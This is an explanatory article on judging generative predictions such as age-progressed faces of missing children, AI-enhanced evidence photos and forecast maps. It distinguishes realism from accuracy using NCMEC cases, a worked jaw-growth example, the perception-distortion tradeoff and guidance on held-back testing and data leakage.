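# Judging generative predictions by realism instead of accuracy

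## What a generative prediction is and how it gets judged

A generative prediction is an image, video, scan or text that a model or an artist produces to show a state nobody has observed. Examples are a picture of how a missing child may look as an adult, a brain scan computed for a date next year, and the seconds of video that a model adds after a clip stops. People usually test a prediction by comparing it with what happened. That is often impossible when someone has to decide whether to trust a generative prediction, so people tend to judge it by how convincing it looks.

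Trenton Duckett was two years old when he vanished from his home in Florida in August 2006. Twenty years later, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit organisation, released a picture of how he may look at 22, as a young man with light hair and dark eyes (*20 Years of Not Knowing*, 2026). The picture is an age progression, an image made from earlier photographs to show how a person may look at a later age. NCMEC's artists spend about eight hours on each one, combining features from photographs of the child's relatives, ideally at the age the child would be now, with their knowledge of how faces grow. A toddler's photograph shows so little about the adult jaw or nose that much of the face at 22 must come from the family and from general patterns of growth. Nobody looking for Trenton can tell how closely the picture resembles him, because they don't know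 what he looks like now.

In October 2026, people on social media compared AI age progressions with their own adult faces. Bored Panda described generated faces with chiselled jaws and fashion-model looks next to real ones that looked ordinary. These comparisons don't give an error rate, because people choose which ones to post and funny misses are shared more widely than accurate predictions.

### Realism, plausibility and accuracy

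Realism is how closely an output resembles real instances of its kind, whoever or whatever they depict. A photograph of any 22-year-old man would be perfectly realistic as a picture of Trenton Duckett at 22. Plausibility is how likely an output seems to a judge who does not know the outcome. A flawless portrait of a man with pale green eyes would be realistic but not very plausible as a prediction for a child with dark eyes. Plausibility also varies with the judge, since a father will notice a chin unlike any in the family that a stranger would miss.

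Accuracy is how close the output is to the outcome of the particular case. Measuring it requires a record of the true outcome, meaning the later or hidden state itself, and a way of measuring closeness. Closeness is harder to measure than it sounds. Stephan, Caple and colleagues (2018), in *An overview of the latest developments in facial imaging*, cite a computer method of age progression that predicted 75% of the head to within 3 millimetres. They add that nobody knows how such a figure relates to whether people recognise the face. A small error around the eyes may matter far more than a larger one on the cheek.

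If "convincing" covers both realism and plausibility, a prediction can be convincing or unconvincing, and right or wrong, which makes four combinations. In the table below, the cases of Daniel Markus and Jaycee Dugard come from NCMEC's *Watching Your Child Grow Up in Pictures* (2022), and the guitar example comes from News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026). The wrinkle filter is an invented example.

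| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Convincing** | The age progression of Daniel Markus, missing since he was two, from which someone recognised him three years later | A police photograph of a bass guitar, in which an AI tool gave the instrument the logo of a cheaper brand |
| **Unconvincing** | The age progression of Jaycee Dugard, which she thought did not look like her until an artist changed the hair colour | A five-year-old's photograph with a wrinkle filter over it, offered as the same person's face at forty |

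The guitar is the clearest of the four cases because the correct answer was known. In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a photograph of a stolen bass they had recovered, with a caption identifying it as a Fender worth $4,299. According to News Wire, which retells a report by the broadcaster RNZ, the original picture had looked "too blurry", and a staff member had used AI to improve it. The tool put the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand, on the headstock. The caption was correct, but commenters believed the clearly drawn false logo instead, and one valued the bass at $600.

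The two cases in the "right" column need more care. Dugard came home after 18 years and said on television that the age progression did not look like her. Her hair had turned brown since childhood, but the artist had left it blonde. When he changed the colour on his screen, she exclaimed, "That's me!" So, at least in her view, the artist had drawn the face correctly and missed only the change in hair colour. But she already knew what she looked like as an adult, and she gave her second verdict on a friendly visit with the artist beside her. Her story does suggest that one wrong cue that has little to do with how a face grows can easily make a fair likeness unconvincing.

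The picture of Daniel Markus counts as "right" because someone recognised him after a television programme showed it. That is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Stephan and colleagues, writing about faces that artists build up from skulls, warn against confusing accuracy with practical usefulness. One recognition is enough for a case to end well, and it can happen by chance or even by mistake. Sometimes a necklace or a shirt in the picture prompts it, and the face plays no part. An inaccurate age progression on a poster can therefore help simply by getting people to look at the case again. Experiments are needed to establish whether artists' age progressions resemble the people they depict, and in 2018 Stephan and colleagues knew of none that had used recognition as the test.

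### Three kinds of unobserved state

A state may be unobserved because it has not happened yet, because it happened out of sight, or because it never will happen. The reason determines whether a true outcome can ever become available.

A prediction of next year's brain scan can be checked against the real scan only if the patient returns and the clinic scans the brain in a comparable way. The prediction can also change the outcome. If a doctor sees a predicted scan of a shrinking brain and changes the treatment, the scan taken a year later no longer shows what would have happened under the old treatment.

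A missing person's present face, or the lettering lost in a blurred photograph, belongs to the second kind. The true answer already exists, and the prediction can be checked against it if someone finds it. For the bass guitar this took about a day, since the store's staff had handled the instrument. For missing children it may take decades. By August 2026 NCMEC's artists had made more than 8,060 age progressions, and 2,120 children whose images they had aged had come back, some of them directly because of the picture. These figures don't give a recovery rate, because one child can have several pictures. A child who stays missing gets a new one every two years until the age of 18 and every five years after that. But for the roughly two thousand children who came back, there is now, at least in principle, a real face to compare with the prediction.

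Reconstructing a masked face is a prediction of the same kind. In January 2026, after an immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "unmask" him in a still from a video. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that the resulting face spread together with a name, and that people turned their anger on at least two men of that name who had no connection with the shooting. The agent's real face existed all along, but reporters identified him, as somebody else, only after the two men had been targeted. PolitiFact (2026) called the images fictional because Grok had filled in the part of the face that the mask covered. NPR printed the generated face beside the masked one, so readers can see what the users started from, but not how far the result was from the agent's real features.

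How a treated patient would have fared without treatment is a state of the third kind. Only one of the two courses happens, so there will never be a record of the other. Other patients who went untreated can show what tends to happen to people like this one, but a generated scan of this particular brain "without the drug" goes well beyond what we know about the group.

Sometimes nobody knows which kind a case belongs to. eNCA's *Using AI to help find Mexico's legions of missing children* (2026) describes Regresa, a tool from Mexico's largest public university that ages the faces of missing minors. Its developers built their own image bank from hundreds of photographs and data from 75 Mexican volunteers, because most such software relies on photo databases that do not reflect typical Mexican features. One mother in the story is looking for a son who disappeared in 2015, at 16, and the authorities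 have not established whether he is alive. The tool would produce the same picture of him at 27 either way. If he is alive, somebody could one day check the picture against his face, but if he died at 16, it shows him at an age he never reached.

### Generators, face vectors and reward models

Three sorts of program come up repeatedly in work on these predictions. One produces the outputs and the other two score them.

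A conditional generative model takes an input x and produces an output y that is meant to go with it. For age progression, x might be a childhood photograph and a target age. Developers train the model on a very large number of examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs resemble the examples that accompany such inputs. The trained model is roughly a probability distribution p(y | x), which is high for images that are common given the input and low for the rest. To make a picture, the program draws random numbers z and computes y from x and z. In a diffusion model, a common design for images, z is a field of visual noise. The network removes a little of the noise at each of many steps, guided by x at every step, until a clean picture is left. With fresh noise, the same photograph yields a different adult face that is just as sharp. The sharpness comes from training on sharp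 pictures, so it doesn't show that the child's photograph determined a detail such as the jaw. Where the input leaves a detail open, the model fills in something typical of its training data. Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that an enhanced face may be "visually clear" but "devoid of reality" for the purpose of identifying anyone.

A face-recognition model turns a picture of a face into a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers, often several hundred of them. The software finds the face, crops and straightens it, and passes it through a neural network that computes the list. In training, the developers use many photographs of each of many people, and adjust the network until two photographs of one person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction while photographs of different people give vectors that point apart. A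 usual way to compare two faces with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. With two numbers per face instead of hundreds, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, which is close to the maximum of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. This score is the identity similarity of the two faces, and whoever runs the system chooses a threshold above which a pair counts as a match. Most age progressions start from a childhood photograph, and face recognition has historically been weak on children's faces. *Image conditions for machine-based face recognition of juvenile faces*, a 2019 paper, cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which systems both missed true matches and accepted false ones much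 more often with juveniles than with adults. It also cites a study that found it extremely difficult to verify the identity of children up to the age of eight. The software has advanced since then.

A reward model is a model trained to score outputs, whose scores developers then use to train another model or to select from what it produces. The raw material is usually human comparison. Raters look at two outputs for the same input and pick the better one, and the developers fit a scoring function r so that the preferred output tends to get the higher score. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

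P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a 2-point lead for A means about 88% of raters should choose A. Once fitted, r can replace the raters and score millions of outputs that no person has looked at. The developers can generate a hundred candidates and keep the one with the highest score, or adjust the generator to produce high-scoring outputs more often. The formula doesn't refer to a true outcome, so r will approximate accuracy if the raters saw the true outcome, and plausibility if they saw only the two candidates. The developers may still call it a measure of quality in either case.

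### The question the judge answers

Suppose someone shows a judge a generated face and asks, "Is this right?" The judge cannot answer without the true outcome, but anyone can tell at a glance whether the face looks right, and people readily answer that question instead. Both questions can be answered with a yes, a no or a mark out of ten, so whoever collects the replies can easily record a judgement of plausibility as a measurement of accuracy. A reward model fitted to such replies automatically makes the same substitution, scoring plausibility in place of accuracy.

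A photograph of the true outcome would look real, so an output with three ears is certainly wrong somewhere. But looking real doesn't show that an output is accurate, because many realistic faces are compatible with one photograph of a toddler, and at most one of them is the face that toddler will have as an adult.

The families who receive NCMEC's pictures are judges in this position. NCMEC keeps a new age progression off the missing-child poster for ten days while it waits for the family and the police to approve it. Parents occasionally ask for changes to the hair, eye shape or complexion, or object that the face looks too young or too old. Some of these requests may well improve the likeness, since parents know things about the family that the artist doesn't, but others may make the picture look more like the child they remember. Duane Bowers, a counsellor who works with such families,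 says that at some level they hold on to the face they last saw, and that the new image can look like a stranger's.

Pam Schmidt, whose granddaughter disappeared in 1999 at the age of nine, found some comfort in the pictures because "at least we know what she would look like." Richard Wilson's daughter had been missing for 47 years when he received a new picture of her by post. He planned to frame it and hang it with the family photographs, though he said, "It's a really pretty picture, but I couldn't swear it looks like her."

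## Deciding what the prediction claims

Anyone who evaluates a generative prediction first has to settle what its maker claims for it, because each claim calls for a different test. Richard Wilson could not swear that the picture looked like his daughter, but perhaps nobody had promised him a likeness. The artist may have meant it as the best available estimate of her face, as one of many faces she could have after 47 years, or only as a reminder to look for an older woman. A picture can succeed at one of these and fail at another.

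### Estimates, possible outcomes and illustrations

A best single estimate is the answer a forecaster expects to come closest to the outcome. To test such estimates, an evaluator collects many cases with known outcomes, measures how far each estimate fell from its outcome, and compares the average with that of a simple method on the same cases. As Gneiting explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), the forecaster needs to know beforehand how the evaluator will measure distance, because the best answer depends on it. Suppose a tumour has a 90% chance of staying the same size and a 10% chance of growing by 10 millimetres. The best forecast is 1 millimetre of growth (the mean) under squared error and no growth (the median) under absolute error. Two doctors who agree on these probabilities could give different answers, and the evaluator's choice of score would decide which doctor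 looked better. Scoring forecasts with an unsuitable measure can lead to "grossly misguided conclusions", according to *Coherence and elicitability* (2013).

Someone who presents an output as one possible outcome is claiming that the generator produces each sort of outcome about as often as it occurs in cases like this one. A single output can't confirm or refute this, since even a perfect generator will usually miss the outcome that happens, so the evaluator needs many outputs for each of many cases. If a program generates a hundred adult jaws for each boy, the real jaw should rank among the middle fifty for about half of the boys. A program can pass this check even if it ignores the boy altogether, so evaluators also use scores that reward a set of outputs for being narrow as well as right.

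A generator's settings can undermine this claim. Many image generators use guidance, a setting that makes the output follow the user's input more closely. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) shows mathematically that stronger agreement with the input moves the outputs away from the distribution the model has learned for that input. So a strongly guided image may match its description well but be a poor sample of what could happen.

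An illustration shows what to expect in general, like a picture in a health leaflet of how smoking ages a face. The evaluator can check it against general facts, but should give it no credit for happening to match a particular person. *Parental reference photos do not always improve the accuracy* (Provenzano, Lampinen and colleagues, 2020), a study of age progressions, gives average nose widths for boys of European descent of 28.39 millimetres at age five and 32.57 at twelve. A drawing that ages a typical boy in this group from five to twelve should therefore widen the nose by about 15%. The evaluator should also ask viewers what they think the picture shows. If most of them take it for a forecast of one person's face, it has failed as an illustration, however well drawn.

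The maker should state whether a prediction is an estimate or just one possible outcome before anyone knows the result. Otherwise a good match can be counted as a successful estimate, and a miss excused as only one possibility. How people will use a prediction is often a better guide to what it claims than its caption. A missing-person poster captioned "How he may look at 22" describes a possible outcome, but a shop assistant who compares it with a customer is using it as an estimate. A portrait can also combine features the artist inferred with others added only to complete the face. An artist has to draw hair, for example, even with no idea of its colour, as happened with Jaycee Dugard. A caption could tell viewers which features were inferred.

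### Five ways to predict a boy's jaw

Growth of the lower jaw is a single number, so we can calculate exactly how well each sort of prediction would do. Provenzano and colleagues cite a study that measured the same children repeatedly, in which the lower jaws of boys in their early teens grew by an average of 0.21 centimetres a year, with a standard deviation of 0.12. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, 0.0144. We assume that growth follows a normal distribution. This is slightly wrong, because it implies that about 4% of jaws shrink, but it makes little difference here.

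The example also assumes that the input, meaning whatever the forecaster knows about the boy, explains half the variance. I chose half to keep the arithmetic simple, and real inputs may explain more or less. The systematic review *Growth Prediction in Orthodontics* describes programs that predicted the length of girls' lower jaws after puberty to within 3 millimetres. This is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the final length is already there when the forecast begins, and a girl's lower jaw grows by only about 2.2 millimetres in an average year of her early teens.

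A boy's growth can now be written as

X = m + e

where m is the average growth of all boys with the same input as his, and e is the part that the input leaves open. Each has a variance of 0.0072, and they are independent. The score is the expected squared error, which is the average of (X − prediction)² over many boys. One rule does most of the work: when two independent quantities have the same mean, their average squared difference is the sum of their variances.

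If the forecaster ignores the input and predicts the growth of a randomly chosen boy, the real and predicted growth are independent, each with a variance of 0.0144. The expected squared error is therefore 0.0144 + 0.0144 = 0.0288. If he always predicts the mean, 0.21, the prediction has no variance and the expected squared error falls to 0.0144.

A forecaster who uses the input can pick a random boy with the same input. The prediction is then m + e′, where e′ is a fresh draw with the same distribution as e. Subtracting it from X leaves e − e′, so the mean squared error is 0.0072 + 0.0072 = 0.0144. Predicting m leaves only e, which reduces the error to 0.0072. No other prediction computed from the input has a smaller error, because its squared distance from m is added to the 0.0072.

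The predictions m vary less than real boys do. Their standard deviation is √0.0072, or about 0.085, instead of 0.12. A forecaster can restore the natural spread by multiplying each prediction's distance from 0.21 by √2, which gives 0.21 + √2(m − 0.21). The error is then e − (√2 − 1)(m − 0.21), and its average square is

0.0072 + (√2 − 1)² × 0.0072 ≈ 0.0084

| Prediction | Expected squared error (cm²) | Standard deviation of the predictions (cm) |
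|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all boys | 0.0288 | 0.12 |
| Average of all boys, every time | 0.0144 | 0 |
| Random draw given the input | 0.0144 | 0.12 |
| Mean given the input | 0.0072 | 0.085 |
| Mean given the input, rescaled | 0.0084 | 0.12 |

Both kinds of random draw look perfectly realistic as a set, so a statistician could not tell a thousand draws of either kind from a thousand real measurements. Yet the draws made without any information about the boy have twice the error of the draws given the input, and a test of realism cannot detect that difference. The least realistic list, 0.21 repeated a thousand times, is exactly as accurate as the draws given the input.

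That tie depends on the share of variance that the input explains. If the share is s, a draw given the input has a squared error of 2(1 − s) × 0.0144, so it beats the plain average only when s is more than one half. When s is 0.3, the draw's error is 0.0202, compared with 0.0144 for the average. So a company that knows little about a child and generates one realistic face may have a larger squared error than if it gave every child of that age and sex the same average face. The mean given the input has an error of (1 − s) × 0.0144, which is never larger than the plain average's error.

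The choice of baseline matters too. A no-change baseline uses the last known record as the prediction, which here means predicting no growth. Its error is 0.21² + 0.0144 = 0.0585, so even a random draw from all boys does much better. A developer could truthfully advertise beating this baseline without using any information about the individual child.

The rescaled mean restores the full natural spread with little extra error, but it does so by exaggerating. If boys with a certain input grow by 0.30 centimetres on average, the rescaled prediction for each of them is 0.34.

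### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that this conflict between realism and accuracy extends far beyond jaws. They studied image restoration, which means recovering an image X from a damaged copy Y. A restoration program produces an output X̂ using only Y and perhaps some random numbers. Its distortion is the average of Δ(X, X̂), where Δ is any measure of dissimilarity that is zero for identical images, so low distortion means high accuracy. The program's perceptual quality depends on d(p_X, p_X̂), which measures how far the distribution of outputs is from that of real images. This distance is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it does not depend on which output belongs to which original.

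The definition of realism can be connected to an experiment in which a judge sees one image, equally likely to be real or generated, and says which it is. Even an ideal judge is right with probability at most ½ + ½d, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated images. When the distributions match, the judge can do no better than chance.

The tradeoff concerns the best realism available at each level of accuracy:

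P(D) = the smallest d(p_X, p_X̂) of any method whose distortion is at most D

By the theorem, P(D) never rises as D increases, and the curve is convex if d is convex in its second argument, as most common choices are. No method can reach the region below the curve. A method on the sloping part of the curve can gain realism only by giving up accuracy, and vice versa. Convexity makes this tradeoff harshest at the two ends, where a method that is already very accurate or very realistic must lose a lot of the other quality to improve a little further.

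Blau and Michaeli also proved that, for squared error, perfect realism never requires more than twice the smallest possible error. The proof uses the same calculation as the jaws example. Random draws given the input are perfectly realistic as a set and have exactly twice the minimum error, so the best realistic method cannot have a larger error than that. It can have a smaller one, as with the rescaled mean, whose error is 0.0084 compared with a bound of 0.0144.

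Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the whole curve for squared error. They measured realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is roughly how far one has to shift the values in one distribution to turn it into the other. The smallest error at a realism distance P is

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)², for P up to P*

where D* is the error of the mean given the input and P* is the distance between the distribution of those means and that of real outcomes. For the jaws, P* is the difference between the two standard deviations, 0.12 − 0.085 = 0.035, and setting P to zero gives 0.0072 + 0.0012 = 0.0084. No perfectly realistic method can do better than the rescaled mean here. Going only halfway towards perfect realism adds just a quarter of the extra error.

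Real programs have shown the same pattern. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge small photographs fourfold, and none combined the lowest errors with the highest realism. The most realistic had nearly twice the mean squared error of the most accurate. *Fast Training-free Perceptual Image Compression* (2025) reports a similar result for compressed pictures of bedrooms, where gains in realism began to level off once the squared error had roughly doubled.

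The best realistic method has at most twice the minimum error, but a poor one can have much more. Drawing at random from all boys gives four times the minimum error, and would give twenty times the minimum if the input explained 90% of the variance. Realism can also improve without reducing accuracy. A method far from the curve can improve both, and if the input fully determines the outcome, the two do not conflict. Distortion and realism are averages over many cases, so one particular face looking real is not evidence that it is wrong.

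How much error realism adds depends on who judges it and how. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model*, require the outputs to be realistic for each input separately. The rescaled mean fails this requirement because it gives every boy with the same input the same number, while real boys with that input differ. In the normal case, perfect realism of this kind gives exactly twice the minimum error, or 0.0144 for the jaws. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, describe the same exact doubling for one form of data compression. A generator needs this stricter realism if its maker presents the outputs as possible outcomes for this particular boy, and for that claim the earlier bound of at most twice the minimum error becomes exactly twice.

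Human judges are usually less strict. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, point out that people quickly spot faults in a single image but miss many faults in a set. For example, people could not tell fresh natural images from images drawn at random from a very large fixed collection. Similarly, a mother who receives the prediction "0.21 centimetres" for her son will find nothing odd about it, because only someone who sees the whole list will notice that every boy got the same figure.

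### Why averages look blurred

An average growth figure of 0.21 centimetres looks normal because some boys do grow by that amount, but an average of many faces usually doesn't look like any real person. Suppose that, given a childhood photograph, the edge of the adult jaw is equally likely to fall at any of ten neighbouring pixels, with light skin on one side and a dark background on the other. Averaging the ten possible pictures replaces the edge with a gradual change in brightness from skin to background. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to produce this gradient, because the squared error of an image is the sum of the errors at its pixels, so the best value for each pixel is its average across the possible pictures.

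Rain maps blur for the same reason. Suppose a storm will drop 10 millimetres of rain on one of two valleys, with equal probability. A sharp map that puts all the rain in one valley has no error half the time. Otherwise it is off by 10 millimetres in both valleys, a squared error of 10² + 10² = 200, so its expected squared error is 100. A map that shows 5 millimetres in each valley always has a squared error of 5² + 5² = 50. The blurred map has the lower expected error, even though it shows light rain in both valleys and that certainly won't happen.

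The most probable picture avoids the blur of the average but can look just as wrong. Blau and Michaeli added noise to pictures of handwritten digits, about one in eleven of which were blank, and had a program recover the originals. The averages were blurry. The most probable answers were sharp, but more of them were blank as the noise increased. The blank was by far the most common single picture because all blanks are identical, while handwritten digits vary. *What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) gives a simpler example. If a coin lands heads slightly more often than tails, the most probable long sequence of tosses is all heads, but anyone who saw a simulator produce it would suspect a bug.

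When a forecast is offered as the best single estimate under squared error, an evaluator who marks it down for blur is penalising the right answer.

### The case for sharp predictions

The right answer to that question may still be useless. A witness cannot compare a stranger's chin with a grey smear. The blurred rain map is more dangerous, because if a valley floods at 8 millimetres, the map shows no flood anywhere even though one is certain. The sharp map always shows a flood and puts it in the right place half the time. Someone deciding whether to call out the emergency services should prefer the sharp map, even though its squared error is twice as large.

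Squared error is only one measure of accuracy. An evaluator could instead check whether a forecast correctly showed a flood, or whether a face-recognition model matches a predicted face to the real one. Shifting the whole head slightly would add a lot of squared error without making the person harder to recognise. Blau and Michaeli's theorem also covers these measures if they compare an output with the true image, but the conflict with realism tends to be milder for measures that capture what an image shows rather than its exact pixels.

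Sharp predictions can also mislead, because some of their detail may be invented. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) shows that a compression program required to be perfectly realistic cannot leave out a component of the signal just because it carries little information. It has to fill that component with realistic variation. That might mean inventing freckles on a face, which does little harm if viewers know they are invented, but it could also mean inventing a lesion in a brain scan. *HalluGen* (2025) warns that emphasizing realism can produce plausible but incorrect structures, and that scores based on neural-network features can miss small ones because these scores combine errors over the whole image.

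A forecaster can avoid much of this danger by showing several sharp predictions instead of one. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason for drawing these predictions at random. When the input is computed directly from the true image, such as a shrunken copy, only random draws given that input are perfectly realistic as a set and also give back the same small copy when shrunk again. Such draws also show people what the input leaves uncertain. With a single sharp rain map, officials may send every sandbag to one valley, but if some maps show the storm over that valley and others show it over a second, they know to prepare both.

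## Obtaining the true outcome

A forecaster can check a predicted rain map the next morning, but checking a prediction of how a two-year-old will look at 22 takes twenty years, unless the evaluator uses someone who is already 22. In this held-back test, the evaluator gives the predictor a photograph of the person at two, hides one taken at 22, and compares the prediction with the hidden photograph. The alternative is to record predictions now and wait for the outcomes.

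Testing a prediction against a withheld photograph can give an answer within days, but the predictor may have already seen the photograph. Waiting for the outcome removes most of that risk but takes as many years as the prediction looks ahead. Stored predictions also need protection against tampering. The predictor can deposit them with a third party or publish a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code computed from its contents. Changing a single pixel changes the code, so anyone can confirm years later that the file is the original.

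NCMEC's age progressions of children who later came home amount to lodged predictions, although nobody made them for a test.

### Running a held-back test

1. **Choose the subjects.** The evaluator writes down a rule before looking at any later photographs, such as "everyone in the archive with one picture at age five to seven and another at 24 to 26". Everyone who fits the rule goes in, or a random sample of them. Choosing by eye would repeat the fault of the social-media comparisons.
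2. **Fix the input and the horizon.** Every predictor gets the same material and the same target age. The starting age matters as much as the number of years. Ricanek, Sethuram and colleagues (2008), in *Craniofacial Aging*, treat childhood growth and adult ageing as distinct processes, and report that adult faces change little in the twenties and usually most in the forties and fifties.
3. **Seal the later record.** Someone who makes no predictions keeps the later photographs and removes clues to them from the input, such as names and captions. The evaluator also settles the scores and baselines now, since anyone who has seen the results can find a score that flatters a favourite.
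4. **Collect the predictions.** There is a deadline, and a predictor who submits several faces for one person must name a first choice. A predictor who skips a case gets the baseline's score for it, or else leaving out the hard cases would pay.
5. **Open the records and score.** The evaluator scores every prediction, along with baselines such as the unaltered early photograph, and publishes all the results. Each person counts once, however many photographs there are.

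Real tests involve compromises. *MeInTime* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that repairs a damaged photograph using pictures of the same person at another age. The test used 100 celebrities, with an average gap of 26 years between the hidden photograph and the helping pictures. The hidden photographs measured 112 by 112 pixels, so another program enlarged them to 512 by 512. That is 21 pixels for every original one, so much of the fine detail in the "true" faces is itself estimated by a program.

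They also used a face-recognition model to filter out photographs that seemed to show the wrong person. This is sensible for pictures from the web, because a mislabelled photograph makes a good prediction look bad. But the filter can also remove correct photographs of the people whose faces changed most, which makes the test easier. Someone should check the rejected photographs before discarding them.

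### Photographs of the same people over time

A held-back test needs longitudinal data, and few face collections have much of it. Georgopoulos, Panagakis and Pantic (2018), in *Modeling of Facial Aging and Kinship*, surveyed 26 collections with age labels and found that many contain plenty of faces but few pictures of the same person at different ages. The table describes the four collections researchers have used most for adults, as well as a new collection of very young children from *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026).

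| Collection | People | Photographs | Time span per person | Source | Known defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FG-NET (2004) | 82 | 1,002 | Up to 54 years | Volunteers' family albums | Few people, mostly white; varied poses and expressions |
| MORPH (2006) | 515 or 628 in Album 1; 13,673 in Album 2 | 1,690 in Album 1; 55,608 in Album 2 | Album 1: 6.45 years on average, 20.3 at most | Album 1: scanned prints, some from the 1960s; Album 2: digital photographs | Mostly men; very few Asian or Hispanic people |
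| CACD (2014) | 2,000 | 163,446 | Up to 10 years | Google Images | Celebrities, mostly white; ages based on estimated birth years |
| AgeDB (2017) | 568 | 16,488 | 50.3 years on average | Google Images, collected by hand | Celebrities; small pictures; conflicting accounts of the age labels |
| Infants and Toddlers Longitudinal Face (2026) | 30 | 630 | About 2 years | Seven sessions with one model of camera | Very few children, none over three |

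Even basic facts about these collections are uncertain. Ricanek and colleagues, who built MORPH, give two different figures for the number of people in Album 1. Song and colleagues write in one place that an age-estimation program labelled AgeDB, and in another that its ages are verified. They also estimate that most people in AgeDB have photographs spanning less than 15 years. This is incompatible with the average span of 50.3 years in the survey by Georgopoulos and colleagues, because if half the people had spans under 15 years, the rest would need to average more than 85. Calculating the spans from the files would be safer than relying on either figure.

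Other recent collections are better controlled but still cover short periods. *Mitigating Longitudinal Performance Degradation in Child Face Recognition Using Synthetic Data* (2026) uses Young Face Aging, a set of classroom photographs of children, mostly aged 4 to 14, whom researchers followed for up to about three years. *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025) uses 2,779 recordings made between June 2022 and February 2025, each with 13 pictures from different angles. None of these covers a period close to the twenty years between Trenton Duckett's last photograph and his latest age progression.

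### Why one photograph per person is not enough

FFHQ-Aging contains about 70,000 portraits from Flickr, sorted into age groups. It is cross-sectional, meaning it doesn't follow individuals through life. A model can learn from it what sixty-year-olds look like, such as their wrinkles, grey hair and heavier eyelids. But it can't be used to test whether the model correctly predicts how a particular twenty-year-old will look at sixty.

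Checking whether a generator correctly predicts how a person will age requires photographs of the same person at both ages. Suppose half of all twenty-year-olds have thick eyebrows, and so do half of all sixty-year-olds. People might keep the eyebrows they had, thick eyebrows might become thin and thin ones thick, or eyebrows at twenty might have no bearing on eyebrows at sixty. Photographs grouped by age, without matching individuals, would look the same in all three cases. If people actually keep their eyebrows, a generator that keeps them will always be right, one that swaps them will always be wrong, and one that picks at random will be right half the time. Yet all three will produce a realistic set of sixty-year-olds, half of them with thick eyebrows.

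Cross-sectional data also mix ageing with differences between generations. People who are sixty in 2026 may have smoked more or worn less sunscreen than today's twenty-year-olds will over their lives. A model that compares the two groups will treat the effects of those habits as part of ageing.

Song and colleagues point out the same gap in UTKFace, another popular collection, which has no identity labels. An evaluator can still take foils from such collections or use them to compute an average sixty-year-old face as a baseline.

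### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the predictor was trained on or shown the test outcome, or information about it. The problem is worst with celebrities. The web has thousands of pictures of a famous actor at sixty, and the training data of an image generator trained on the web probably includes some of them. Given a photograph of the actor at twenty, the generator may reproduce the older face from its training data. The result would look like an impressive prediction, but the method would fail on a missing child. Human artists can also draw a celebrity from memory, so the evaluator should ask them afterwards whether they recognised anyone, and exclude those cases.

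The usual precaution is to split the data by person, so that nobody in the test also appears in the training set. Song and colleagues did this when they tested their program on pictures of people at one age. For the cross-age test, they don't report checking whether any AgeDB celebrities were among the 5,405 people in their training set, which also came from celebrity collections. Even a clean split would cover only the last stage of training, because they built their program on Stable Diffusion, an image generator already trained on pictures from the web, and on a face-recognition model trained on millions of people.

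Using a celebrity's photograph taken after training ended is not enough, because the training data may include a picture from the year before, in which the face is almost the same. Private individuals whose adult photographs have never been online are safer test subjects. An evaluator who has only celebrities can compare scores for very famous and little-known people of similar ages. If the scores are much better for the famous ones, memorization is a likely reason. The evaluator can also supply a picture that reveals almost nothing about the adult face, such as an actor's photograph as a newborn. If the generator produces the actor's well-known adult face, it did not infer that face from the newborn photograph.

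Accuracy that stays the same as the horizon grows is also suspicious, since predicting forty years of ageing ought to be harder than predicting five. For 30 of the celebrities, Song and colleagues found an average identity similarity of 0.676 when the helping pictures were taken within ten years of the hidden photograph, and 0.679 when they were taken more than forty years from it. This has an innocent explanation, which is that the program's job was to repair the hidden photograph, so it also received a damaged copy of it. In a test of prediction, giving the program that copy would be leakage.

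### Short time spans

Over a short period, measurement error can hide most of the difference between a good method and a bad one. In the example of boys' jaws, the no-change baseline had an expected squared error of 0.0585 after a year, against 0.0144 for predicting average growth. Suppose that measuring the later jaw adds a random error with a standard deviation of one millimetre, which is a variance of 0.01 square centimetres. The expected squared errors become 0.0685 and 0.0244, so predicting average growth still reduces the error by 64%. If each boy grows at a steady rate, he grows a quarter as much in three months, and both squared errors are a sixteenth as large before measurement error is added. Adding it brings them to 0.0137 and 0.0109, a reduction of only 20%.

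An evaluator can't test a long-range prediction by combining tests over shorter spans. Testing predictions from age two to four on one group of children, and from four to seven on another, does not test a prediction from two to seven. A small error at four may grow by seven, and nobody followed a child for long enough to see it. The evaluator should therefore report results separately for each starting age and horizon, and the developer should make no claims about predictions over gaps longer than the longest one tested.

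### People who drop out

Longer studies tend to lose more participants. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) describes one way to keep them. The researchers photographed the eyes of 276 children at local schools in Potsdam, New York, in 14 rounds over nine years. After the first round, they prioritized recruiting four- and five-year-olds, who had the most school years ahead of them. Half of the children stayed in the study for at least six and a half years.

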